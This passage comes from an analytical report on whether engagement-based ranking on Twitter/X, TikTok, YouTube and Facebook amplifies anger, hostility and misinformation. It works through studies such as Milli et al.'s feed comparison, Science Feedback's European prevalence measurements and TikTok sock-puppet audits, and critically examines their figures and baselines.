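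Cunningham and colleagues warn about this problem and note that comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one doesn't solve it. The ranked feed also uses quality terms, so it may look cleaner even if its engagement terms favour poor material. Many workshop participants still thought they had enough evidence of a real conflict between quality and engagement. They knew their own systems well, but people who attend a workshop on alternatives to engagement may be more inclined than their colleagues to see the faults of ranking by engagement.

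### When provocation earns money

Creators paid by the view have a financial reason to care about ranking. Suppose a cookery channel earns £1 per 1,000 views. A calm video about making bread reaches 20,000 people and earns £20. A video calling everyone who buys sliced bread an idiot reaches 100,000 and earns £100, because annoyed viewers reply and the ranking rewards replies. If the platform stopped rewarding replies in its ranking, most of the extra income might disappear. If it paid creators per reply, the insulting video could earn more even if both videos reached the same number of people.

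BuzzFeed is a documented example of the first arrangement. It had built its business on posts that would spread on Facebook, and Peretti described a divisive list that succeeded where gentler posts failed. BuzzFeed made its money as a publisher, not from a platform paying for reactions, and it isn't clear from his email that BuzzFeed wrote the list to make people angry. Iyer said many publishers told Meta that its incentives led them to produce things they weren't proud of.

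Facebook's researchers wrote in an internal study that an engagement-based algorithm "tends to reward negativity". They thought that some publishers would do the right thing anyway, while others would maximize profits at the expense of their audience's well-being. They concluded that the financial incentives didn't appear to match the company's mission. The BBC published extracts from the study, supplied by the former Meta researcher Matt Motyl, in March 2026.

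Some people running pages didn't need to write anything provocative to attract an audience. Facebook found in 2019 that people in Kosovo and Macedonia ran many of the most popular pages for American identity groups, such as Black Americans and Christians, mainly by copying posts that had already done well. Another internal analysis, reported by TIME, found that pages that gained their audience by resharing unoriginal material supplied nearly two-thirds of the misinformation from pages but less than a fifth of page views. If both figures measure views, these pages showed people at least seven times as much misinformation per view as other pages did. Staff expected that acting against these pages wouldn't reduce how often people logged in, but Zuckerberg appeared to discourage further research.

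In BBC interviews about short video, a former Meta engineer said that senior managers had told his team to allow more "borderline" content, which is harmful but legal, to compete with TikTok. Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommendation system until 2024, told the BBC that its engineers paid little attention to what posts contained and relied on safety teams to remove harmful ones. Meta denied deliberately amplifying harmful content for financial gain, and TikTok said the claims about it were fabricated. Outsiders can't tell how much the feeds changed without access to the tests behind these decisions.

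### What the lawsuits have added

More of Meta's documents have come out through lawsuits about children and teenagers, but they deal mostly with addiction and mental health. In November 2025 lawyers for US school districts filed *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief in a federal case against Meta and other platforms. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reported an allegation in the unredacted filings that Meta shut down a 2020 study called Project Mercury after it found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness.

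That evidence doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because someone who leaves Facebook for a week also gives up its advertisements, notifications and arguments with relatives. The filing also presents only the evidence one side selected. Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025) reported Meta's reply that the full record would show it had spent a decade listening to parents and making changes to protect teenagers.

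Testimony from trials in August 2026 was more closely related to ranking. Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told* reported that Instagram's top data scientist described the company's goal as more visits by teenagers rather than more time in the app, though he admitted that time had also been rising. Visits have the same weakness as retention, since people may open an app out of habit or because of a notification. A company-wide goal also doesn't show how much a reply or a second of watching counts in the ranking.

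Meta settled a separate California case before Zuckerberg could testify to the jury. It agreed to pay $17 billion to resolve claims by 47 states, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The terms include a hard cap on children's daily use and an end to notifications during school hours.

Both sides have disputed how reliable the surviving documents are. During the California trial, the states revealed that Instagram's lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenage safety to reduce the risk of litigation, Law360's *'News To Me'* reported. In Tennessee, a senior Meta analyst said the company should keep its user research private because outsiders would misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. His concern is fair when someone quotes a single slide without describing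 the method behind it. Publishing the full study would address that concern better than keeping it private, and would also let outsiders check whether a result from 2020 still holds.

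## Comparisons of live feeds: does ranking amplify outrage?

Outside researchers can't rerun the tests described in company records, but they can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that copies the feeds on their screens. If the extension collects a ranked feed and an unranked one from the same person at about the same time, the difference shows what ranking added. Two studies did this on Twitter, now X. The first asked people about individual tweets and gives much stronger evidence about outrage than the second, which asked people about their values in general.

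### Ten tweets from each feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the feeds of 806 Twitter users in the United States between 11 and 27 February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user about every tweet.

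For each tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If the tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the opposing side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. They then said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

People could take part up to four times, and they completed 1,730 surveys in total. Immorlica and colleagues appear to have tested their model of creators on the same data. If so, the 1,730 in their test are surveys, not people.

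The supplement that Milli and colleagues released with a preprint of the paper gives the raw percentages:

| Share of tweets | Newest-first feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: author seemed at least slightly angry | 18% | 26% |
| Political tweets: author seemed at least slightly angry | 52% | 62% |
| Political tweets: hostile to the opposing side | 37% | 44% |
| Political tweets: reader felt at least slightly angry | 47% | 51% |

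Ranking therefore raised the share of angry tweets by about 40%. Both feeds showed a similar number of political tweets, but those in the ranked feed were angrier.

The main results are in standard deviations, which here measure how much people's newest-first feeds differ from one another. Ranking raised the anger in tweets by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political tweets. Partisanship and hostility towards the opposing side each rose by 0.24. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). These effects are moderate. If feeds follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 would take a feed from the middle of the range to angrier than about 68% of newest-first feeds, and a rise of 0.24 would make it more hostile than about 59%.

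Labels from GPT-4, a language model, also showed more anger, hostility and partisanship in the ranked feeds, so the results don't depend only on how easily the readers took offence.

### Whether people wanted the angrier tweets

A newest-first baseline reflects whom people follow, but not which posts they like best from those accounts. Someone who follows a calm columnist and a furious one may prefer the furious one. A feed that showed more of the furious columnist would then be angrier than the baseline but also closer to what the user wants. Milli and colleagues asked their last question to address this possibility.

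Across all tweets, people wanted 65% of the ranked ones and 63% of the newest ones, a very small gain for a ranking system that keeps people on the site much longer. Among political tweets, they wanted only 56% of the ranked ones, compared with 60% of the newest, and actively didn't want 22% of the ranked ones, compared with 16% of the newest.

This is good evidence that Twitter's ranking of political tweets departed from what users said they wanted. Users still said they wanted more than half of the political tweets it chose, though, and some may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy reading political arguments.

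### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person didn't want it. The ten tweets with the most points formed the new feed, and chance decided any ties. They also tried a version that settled ties by preferring tweets without hostility towards the opposing side. The table gives each feed's difference from the newest-first feed, in standard deviations:

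| Outcome | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference, ties settled against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |

Ranking by stated preference removed about four-fifths of the hostility that Twitter's ranking had added, and over three-quarters of the added anger. Readers were also happier with the tweets, as expected, since the tweets were chosen according to their own stated preferences.

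The new feed was less hostile mainly because people saw fewer tweets attacking their own political side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. It was less partisan mainly because people saw fewer tweets of any kind from the other side. The new feed and Twitter's did not differ significantly in how they changed people's feelings about either side.

Twitter's own ranking, by contrast, showed readers a larger share of tweets from the other side. In an earlier version of the paper, Milli and colleagues reported that these made up 11% of political tweets in the newest-first feed and 16% in the ranked one, while the share from the reader's own side rose from 48% to 50%. They found no sign of a "filter bubble", in which ranking hides opposing views. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore produce a calmer feed that is also more of an echo chamber.

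That risk may depend on the kind of group. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues in which ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people's own racial or religious group. People may favour their own group by reflex in some areas but deliberately in politics.

The version that broke ties against hostile tweets avoided the echo chamber. The tie-breaking rule could make a difference because ties were common. Each person had rated about 18 distinct tweets and wanted about 11 of them, for a feed with ten places. The rule only chose among tweets with the same score, so the feed matched users' answers just as well. But a "yes" could mean that someone loved a tweet or just didn't mind it, and a finer scale would produce fewer ties.

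The small number of tweets limits all of these results. A platform chooses from thousands of candidates, while this feed had about twenty, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking. A larger pool might let people fill the whole feed with their own side, but they might also welcome polite tweets from the other side if it contained any. The experiment can't show which would happen. It also used people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict them from a small number of surveys, so its feed would probably match people's wishes less closely. Milli and colleagues treated this part of the study as exploratory and did not preregister it.

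### Reuters, Musk and the newest-first baseline

The choice of baseline may have exaggerated how much Twitter's ranking amplifies anger. A newest-first feed shows more tweets from accounts that post often, and many of those accounts are news organizations. The news agency Reuters supplied 532 tweets to the newest-first feeds and 14 to the ranked ones. If agency headlines are calmer than most tweets, part of the measured rise in anger comes from showing fewer of them. A baseline with one random post from each followed account would show how large that part is.

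Elon Musk's tweets appeared 151 times in the newest-first feeds and 1,387 times in the ranked ones, about 8% of everything the ranked feeds contained. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost his posts, which Musk denied. The comparison measures everything Twitter's system did that month, including any special treatment of its owner, so it can't isolate the effect of ranking by predicted engagement.

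The baseline could also make the effect look smaller than it is. Authors who adapt to ranking change what appears in both feeds, and people choose whom to follow partly based on what a ranked feed has shown them.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey, and 77% of them leaned left. But the political effects were similar for right-leaning users, who also felt worse about the other side. The study recorded feelings just after each tweet, so longer experiments that change people's feeds, such as one on Bluesky, are better suited to showing whether those feelings last.

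### Comparing feeds with people's values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, considered the question in terms of users' values. In September and October 2024 they collected the For You and Following feeds of 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They used the Following feed, which shows posts from accounts the person follows, as the baseline and called it the inventory.

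They measured values with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which groups 19 basic values into four clusters. "Conservation" covers tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, and "self-transcendence" covers caring for others and for nature. The other two are "openness to change" and "self-enhancement". Participants reported their own values, and the researchers used a language model trained on human ratings to label the values in each post.

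Epstein and colleagues then estimated which values made a post from the inventory more likely to reach For You. Conservation had the largest positive coefficient (0.133), followed by openness to change (0.034). The coefficients for self-enhancement (−0.036) and self-transcendence (−0.054) were negative, so the feed demoted posts expressing those values.

For each participant, they compared the order of that person's values with the order of the values the feed amplified. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. They also compared people's values with the posts they followed, liked, reposted and replied to:

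| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values that For You amplifies | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the posts For You picked from those accounts for Democrats tended to express other values. This mismatch was modest, and for Republicans it was close to zero. In a second study with the same design, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037), so the evidence supports a mismatch only for Democrats.

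Participants mostly hadn't noticed. When asked which values they thought the feed amplified, both groups described a feed slightly in line with their own.

### Rage bait, or the same tilt for everyone?

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but they sometimes reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions, yet X's 2023 weights counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a predicted like. If Democrats argue with posts that offend their values, the system may show them more such posts, which they may argue with too. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* focused mainly on this explanation.

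The researchers recorded 961 interactions by 149 people over 24 hours, of which 6.8%, or about 65, were replies. Split between two parties, that is very little evidence for a correlation of −0.070. The weights may also have changed by autumn 2024.

A simpler explanation is that X may have favoured the same values in everyone's feed. The paper's main results give one amplification coefficient for each value, not a separate one for each user. A feed that favours the same values for everyone will conflict with some people's values more than others', even if nobody replies in anger.

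Suppose a feed favours tradition most, then security, then independence, then caring. Ann's priorities, in order, are caring, independence, security and tradition, so her correlation with the feed is −1. Bob's are tradition, caring, security and independence, so his correlation is 0.4. Both see the same feed, which uses no information about either. If Democrats' priorities are more like Ann's and Republicans' more like Bob's, this would produce the kind of gap that Epstein and colleagues found.

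Some of their other results fit this explanation. The posts with the most likes, reposts and replies across X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', so favoring popular posts could tilt everyone's feed toward Republicans' values. The two explanations can both be true, for instance if angry replies from some users make a post popular and X then shows it to everybody.

Researchers could separate the explanations by estimating amplification for each user. If personal replies drive the mismatch, people who often argue with posts they dislike should get more of those posts than people who never reply. If the algorithm favors such posts for everyone, the two groups should get about the same number. A better test would be to have the algorithm ignore replies from a random group of users and see whether their feeds change. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal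 test.

A post can also conflict with a reader's values without provoking outrage. For example, a post praising Sunday lunch with the grandparents may express tradition, which a reader might rank last, without annoying that reader. Milli and colleagues asked directly about anger and hostility, so their study is better evidence on whether ranking favours provocative posts.

Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates the finding when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with. In the paper, likes and reposts clearly matched people's values, and the only exception was replies by Democrats. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed built around people's values could become an echo chamber. That warning applies to designs such as the one Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*.

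### How X responded

X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, replied in a post that the finding was "no longer true". He confirmed much of the suspected mechanism, saying that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest cause of people seeing rage bait, and that X knew angry replies led to more of it. He said X had since multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts from friends, and that this had cut rage bait by roughly 90%.

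The admission is useful evidence because an insider had little reason to invent it. It supports the idea that replies spread rage bait on X, though it doesn't explain the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The claimed improvement is harder to assess because Bier didn't define rage bait or publish the test.

The two imaginary posts from the first section show how such a boost could work. Under the August 2026 weights, the calm post about a railway station scored 0.075 and the insulting one about train passengers scored 0.16. If the boost applies to the reply term, the calm post's score rises to 0.425 when a friend wrote it, which puts it above a stranger's insult. But if a friend wrote the insult, its score rises to 2.26. The boost therefore helps only to the extent that friends provoke people less than strangers do.

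### Divisive political video on TikTok

Short-video feeds have no obvious unranked version to compare with, so researchers often look at which videos do well. Solovev, Drolsbach and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election*, studied 25,292 videos from 727 accounts belonging to German politicians and parties. The videos covered the nine months up to the election on 23 February 2025. Software transcribed the speech, and language models labelled its tone. The comparisons allow for differences between accounts, parties and months, and for features such as a video's length:

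| Feature of the video | Likes | Comments | Shares | Views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to another group | +49% | +79% | +57% | +37% |
| Disgust | +52% | +68% | +98% | +50% |
| Anger | +17% | no clear difference | +15% | +9% |
| High "relatability" | −39% | −28% | −53% | −37% |

Hostility was much more strongly linked to engagement than anger was. Angry videos didn't clearly attract more comments, which doesn't fit well with the theory that anger spreads by making people reply. But a single angry sentence was enough to label a whole video angry, and 72% of videos from the far-right AfD met that standard, so the label may have mixed furious speeches with fairly ordinary complaints.

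Ranking and viewers' tastes are hard to separate in these figures. TikTok's ranking helps determine how many people see a video, and their reactions help determine what TikTok shows next. Hostile videos got 79% more comments but only 37% more views, or about 31% more comments per view, so viewers seem to have reacted more strongly to them. If TikTok's ranking favors videos that get more reactions, it would then show these videos to more people, but news coverage or links from elsewhere could also have raised the number of views.

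Solovev and colleagues make no causal claim, although their title is worded more strongly. They compare political videos with other political videos, which can show what kind of video did better but not what people would have watched under a different ranking.

A study of the 2024 US presidential election, *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin, 2025), reached a similar result. In a sample of 51,680 political videos, toxic and partisan ones consistently attracted more engagement. Toxicity and attention were particularly high around immigration and election fraud. Republican-leaning videos tended to reach more viewers, while Democratic-leaning ones drew more comments and shares. Biswas and colleagues controlled for views when estimating interactions, according to an appendix, *Regression model selection, specification, and full results*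 (2025). This helps separate how strongly people reacted from how many people a video reached, but it doesn't explain why some videos reached more people.

A sock-puppet audit, in which researchers run artificial accounts, observes recommendations more directly. In *TikTok’s recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues trained accounts on Republican or Democratic videos and recorded what TikTok recommended. The accounts watched 394,000 videos between April and November 2024. Republican accounts received 11.8% more videos matching their party than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received 7.5% more videos from the opposing party. The imbalance remained after the researchers controlled for the videos’ popularity, and videos attacking a party accounted for most of it.

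The audit compared each side's accounts with the other's, so it can show whether TikTok treated the two parties unequally, but not whether its ranking shows more attacks than an unranked feed would. Because the accounts were artificial, the audit also can't show how TikTok responds when a real person gets angry.

### Does anger draw clicks?

Lagidze (2026), in *If you think anger is what keeps us going back to outlets*, argued that 22,743 headline tests contradict the popular belief that anger sells. Upworthy, a website known for clickbait, ran the tests between January 2013 and April 2015, showing randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same story. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, excluded tests that didn't compare different headlines and analysed the remaining 12,448, which had about 2.8 million clicks.

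Each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so each one added about three clicks for every 10,000 times Upworthy showed the headline. Sad words raised the click rate, while joyful and fearful words lowered it. Words associated with anger made no detectable difference.

Anger may still have an effect. Robertson and colleagues also tested whether they could rule out an effect large enough to matter, and the result was inconclusive. In their exploratory work, headlines that scored high for "outrage", which they treated as a blend of basic emotions, got more clicks.

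Counting angry words is also a crude way to measure anger. It would flag an Upworthy headline saying that a man's views on cannabis would make both sides angry, though this was a teaser that probably enraged nobody. It would miss a plain headline saying that councillors had voted themselves a pay rise, which might enrage many residents.

Upworthy randomly assigned different headlines to the same story, so its tests can show that wording caused people to click. None of the feed comparisons controls a post's content as well. But the Upworthy tests involved one website more than a decade ago, and they don't show how a ranking system would have used the clicks.

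Lagidze suggests that the target of the anger matters more than the anger itself, citing a 2021 study by Rathje and colleagues of 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts. For news outlets, each word about the opposing political side was associated with 35% to 57% more shares. Across all the accounts, such words predicted shares about 4.8 times as strongly as negative words did. The German TikTok results also suggest this, but both studies are observational, and neither controls for how ranking affected who saw the posts.

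Robertson and colleagues note that people click in private but share publicly, often to show which side they are on. An angry headline might therefore attract shares and replies without getting extra clicks. On a feed that rewards shares and replies, that can be enough to raise the post's rank.

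## Inaccurate video: how common it is and what ranking adds

Inaccuracy is harder to measure than anger because someone has to check each claim. Fact-checkers have checked large samples of posts in four European countries, which gives a fair idea of how common inaccurate posts are. How much ranking contributes is harder to measure because short-video feeds have no obvious baseline. Researchers have therefore mostly used artificial accounts or compared accounts that spread false claims with accounts that don't.

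### A quarter of what?

*Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, by the fact-checking non-profit Science Feedback, covers six large platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. It is part of the SIMODS project (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically).

The project asked all six platforms for a random sample of posts, but only LinkedIn supplied one, so the researchers searched the other five. The project's fact-checkers chose about 100 search terms in each language on five topics: health, climate change, migration, national politics and the war in Ukraine. Half were neutral, such as "migrants". The others were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". The researchers collected about 3.3 million posts in total, with 18 billion views.

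A language model filtered out posts that had nothing to do with public affairs. The researchers then sampled about 500 posts for each platform in each country, choosing posts in proportion to their views so that the sample reflected what people saw rather than what creators uploaded. A professional fact-checker labelled every post, and a second one independently checked a fifth of them. The two agreed 85% of the time.

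Science Feedback calculated prevalence like this:

**prevalence = false or misleading posts ÷ (false or misleading + credible + unverifiable posts)**

The unverifiable posts are mostly opinions. These are the results for all four countries together:

| Platform | Prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 22.6–27.5% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 13.2–16.8% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 10.6–13.9% |
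| X | 10.6% | 9.0–12.2% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 6.5–9.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0.5–1.5% |

The TikTok figure, a quarter, is the share of views on the five topics that went to false videos. It leaves out dancing, football, recipes and everything else unrelated to public affairs. If the five topics made up a tenth of all TikTok viewing, false videos on them would account for 2.5% of the total. Because the figure is based on views, one false video with two million views counts as much as 200 with 10,000 each.

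The search terms may also push the figure up, because fact-checkers kept an ambiguous or misinformation-related term only if a trial search found a viral false post among the first 20 results. The formula also leaves out two kinds of post about the same topics: abusive posts, and "borderline" posts that support a misleading story without making a plainly false claim. Adding them to the total would lower TikTok's figure to about 19%, based on Science Feedback's other percentages. But many people would count borderline posts as part of the problem, and false and borderline posts together come to 40.5% on TikTok.

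Limiting the measurement to certain topics is reasonable, since accurate football clips do little to help a person looking for health advice. Health accounted for 43% of the false posts across the six platforms. The most common misleading message in the whole sample was that diet, natural products or folk remedies can treat major diseases, so the herbal tea video from the first section is fairly typical.

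### How much the search terms matter

The confidence intervals in the table account for sample size and disagreement between fact-checkers, but not for the choice of search terms. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that choice matters, using data from the project's first measurement in March and April 2025.

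The researchers repeatedly drew a new list of search terms at random from the original list, so that some terms appeared more than once and others dropped out. Each time, they recalculated prevalence from the posts the new list would have found. The estimated prevalence on TikTok that spring was 20.1%, with an ordinary confidence interval of 17.9% to 22.6%. Allowing for the choice of terms widened the interval to 12.6% to 25.5%. Correcting for fact-checkers' likely mistakes made much less difference, moving the estimate only to 20.8%.

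Amarasinghe and colleagues also calculated false posts as a share of all the TikTok posts the fact-checkers looked at, including irrelevant ones the filter had failed to remove. That share was 11.2%, just over half the main estimate.

Prevalence on TikTok differed greatly between countries. In the spring, it was 43% in French and 8% in Polish, though the French figure could be anywhere from 23% to 53% after allowing for the search terms. A single percentage for "TikTok in Europe" hides most of this variation and is higher because of France.

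Between the spring and October, the estimate rose from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from about 8.5% to 12% on YouTube. The project used the same search framework both times, so unusual search terms should have affected both measurements similarly. But in October the researchers also collected videos through research tools that TikTok and YouTube had opened to them, which may explain part of the rise. The order of the platforms is more reliable than the trend, since TikTok ranked highest and LinkedIn lowest under every method that Amarasinghe and colleagues tried.

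### The "misinformation premium"

Science Feedback also compared accounts that had posted at least two false or misleading items with accounts whose posts were at least 95% credible. Per 1,000 followers, the first group's posts averaged about 11 times as many likes, comments and shares on YouTube and about twice as many on TikTok. Science Feedback calls this the "misinformation premium" and treats it as a sign that platforms' algorithms amplify misleading content.

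Part of the gap comes from the size of the accounts. Small accounts tend to get more reactions per follower than large ones, whatever they post, and low-credibility accounts are usually smaller. The credible YouTube channels averaged about 1.5 million subscribers and the low-credibility ones 440,000. An appendix to Science Feedback's report compares accounts of similar size by dividing them into four bands. The figures are interactions per post per 1,000 followers, and the ratios are calculated from them:

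| Size of account | YouTube: credible | YouTube: low-credibility | Ratio | TikTok: credible | TikTok: low-credibility | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 4.6 | 23.5 | 5.1 | 46.4 | 43.3 | 0.9 |
| Second | 1.2 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 25.6 | 26.3 | 1.0 |
| Third | 0.62 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| Largest | 0.24 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 20.0 | 2.2 |

On YouTube, low-credibility channels still do better in every size band, but by much less than 11 times. On TikTok, the advantage appears only among the largest accounts. Science Feedback's public summary, *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, is therefore wrong to describe the YouTube figure of 11 as a comparison between channels of similar size.

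Measured by views instead of reactions, the gap is about five times on YouTube and still about two times on TikTok. People who saw a low-credibility YouTube video were therefore roughly twice as likely to react to it, which suggests that some of the gap in reactions comes from the audience. Ranking is only one possible reason for the extra views, as with the German political videos on TikTok.

How often accounts post may also matter, because the measure counts reactions per post. A news organisation that publishes 30 clips a day splits its followers' attention between them, so the measure would favour a self-taught health expert who posts twice a week, even if every clip were accurate.

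If ranking consistently favoured low-credibility accounts, they might also gain followers faster. On X they grew by 1.4% a month, compared with 0.4% for credible accounts. On YouTube the two groups grew at about the same rate, and on TikTok the credible accounts grew faster, by 4.3% a month compared with 1.6%. This gives little support to the idea that TikTok gives low-credibility accounts a general advantage, although follower growth is an imperfect test because following matters less for short videos.

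### Synthetic doctors and advertising money

Fact-checkers found AI-generated images or video in 24% of the false posts on TikTok and 19% of those on YouTube. Multiplying these shares by each platform's prevalence of false posts gives about 6% of all sampled posts on TikTok and 2% on YouTube. The true shares may be higher, because the fact-checkers judged by eye and didn't try to identify AI-written scripts.

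More than half of this material on both platforms was about health. In one YouTube video, "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated figure with a white coat and fake diplomas, claims that honey raises testosterone in humans. No solid evidence supports the claim. The video had 61,700 views, and the channel had 27,800 subscribers.

Her video had no label identifying her as synthetic. Across all the platforms, only 16.5% of the false posts with AI-generated elements had a visible label. TikTok puts its label on the video itself, while YouTube usually puts it in the description, where viewers have to look for it. Even with a label, viewers would learn only that the doctor isn't real, not that the claim about honey is unsupported. An accurate video with a synthetic presenter would get the same label.

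AI could increase the number of false videos without any change in ranking. Someone who can make 50 versions of a video in an afternoon needs only one to hold viewers' attention, and an engagement-ranked feed will help identify it. In that case, the maker and the ranking are both partly responsible for how common false videos are, and measuring prevalence can't show how much is due to each.

Advertising income gives people a reason to make inaccurate videos. Science Feedback checked the last ten videos on each YouTube channel that seemed large enough to qualify for a share of advertising income, and counted a channel as earning money if at least three had advertisements. By this measure, 81% of low-credibility channels (83 of 103) were earning money, compared with 90% of credible ones (100 of 111). On Facebook, published lists of approved partners included 22% of eligible low-credibility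 accounts and 51% of credible ones. TikTok, Instagram, X and LinkedIn offered no usable data.

These figures suggest that repeatedly posting false claims doesn't usually stop a YouTube channel from earning money. They don't show how much a channel earned, or whether its false videos earned more than its accurate ones. In January 2026, Science Feedback asked the platforms how much each account earned and whether particular posts contributed, but it had received no reply by publication.

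### What TikTok recommended to 68 artificial accounts

A sock-puppet audit can show how a feed responds to behaviour researchers control. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts through US servers, most in September 2025 and four in January 2026. They gave each account an interest in one of four subjects: climate change, vaccines, flat-Earth belief, and US politics. Among the September accounts, half on each subject took one side and half took the other.

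Each account first searched for its subject and found 25 videos that matched its side. It watched each one to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. After a day's pause, it opened the For You feed for up to an hour a day. A language model classified each video as relevant or irrelevant to the account, based on the video's description and audio transcript. The account skipped irrelevant videos after a second or two.

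The main group of 32 accounts also watched and liked cooking videos whenever TikTok recommended them, although they had never searched for any. Cooking served as a neutral subject for comparison. This is what the eight accounts for each subject saw over 15 days:

| Subject | Videos on the subject | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | 0.05 |
| Vaccines | 126 | 1 |
| Flat Earth | 735 | 6 |
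| US politics | 5,117 | 43 |

Cooking videos gradually took over the feeds of the accounts interested in climate change and vaccines. Flat-Earth videos increased at first, but cooking overtook them after five days. In the accounts interested in US politics, cooking settled at about a quarter of the videos and never overtook politics. Another 32 accounts started with both cooking and one of the four subjects. Cooking dominated nearly all of their feeds, even after the accounts watched 25 more videos on the other subject.

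In these results, watching false videos on TikTok did not always lead to many more. Accounts that had just watched 25 anti-vaccine videos saw only about two videos on vaccines, for or against, in the next 15 days. But flat-Earth believers' accounts got many more flat-Earth videos than sceptics' accounts did, and most of those videos promoted the flat-Earth view.

TikTok may have deliberately limited some subjects. While preparing the audit, Pecher and colleagues found that it often blocked searches about climate change, with a message that the topic was unavailable. They considered whether cooking was more popular, but noted that hashtags about vaccines and US politics had similar numbers of uses and led to very different feeds. This comparison is rough, because a hashtag's total uses are a poor guide to how many new videos appear each day, and people post a great many about politics.

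The design may also exaggerate how far the feeds moved away from false claims. The accounts liked every cooking video they saw, which signaled to TikTok that they wanted more. A person who worries about vaccines but has no interest in cooking might get a different feed. The accounts also never used TikTok's "Not interested" control, so the audit doesn't show whether people could have steered their feeds away from politics.

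Most importantly, the audit recorded the videos' subjects and opinions, not their accuracy. A political video can be true, and an accurate video about vaccines counts towards the 126. TikTok also showed little accurate information about vaccines or the climate to the accounts that were looking for it. The audit would also have missed the folk remedies that were common in the European sample. A feed could show hardly anything about vaccines but still include a video recommending a drink that supposedly cures diabetes, which the account might have liked as a cooking video.

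Four more accounts watched equal numbers of videos for and against Donald Trump. TikTok showed them mostly videos critical of him, and the imbalance grew slightly over time. The earlier audit of the 2024 election found a tilt towards Republican videos. Pecher and colleagues suggest that news events may explain their result, so neither audit is good evidence of a permanent political bias in TikTok's ranking.

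### Drift on YouTube Shorts

Older audits of YouTube followed chains of recommendations to see whether they led to more extreme videos. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of which accounts Twitter made visible, notes that YouTube attracted many of these audits because its data interface used to make them easy.

*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel, 2025) used simulated viewing instead. It started from videos about territorial disputes in the South China Sea, Taiwan's 2024 presidential election and general subjects, and varied how long the simulated viewer watched. According to Pecher and colleagues' summary, the recommendations quickly moved to entertainment and other non-political subjects. A follow-up, *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025), compared the images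 in the recommended videos and again found that subjects drifted. The pattern differed between politically sensitive and general subjects.

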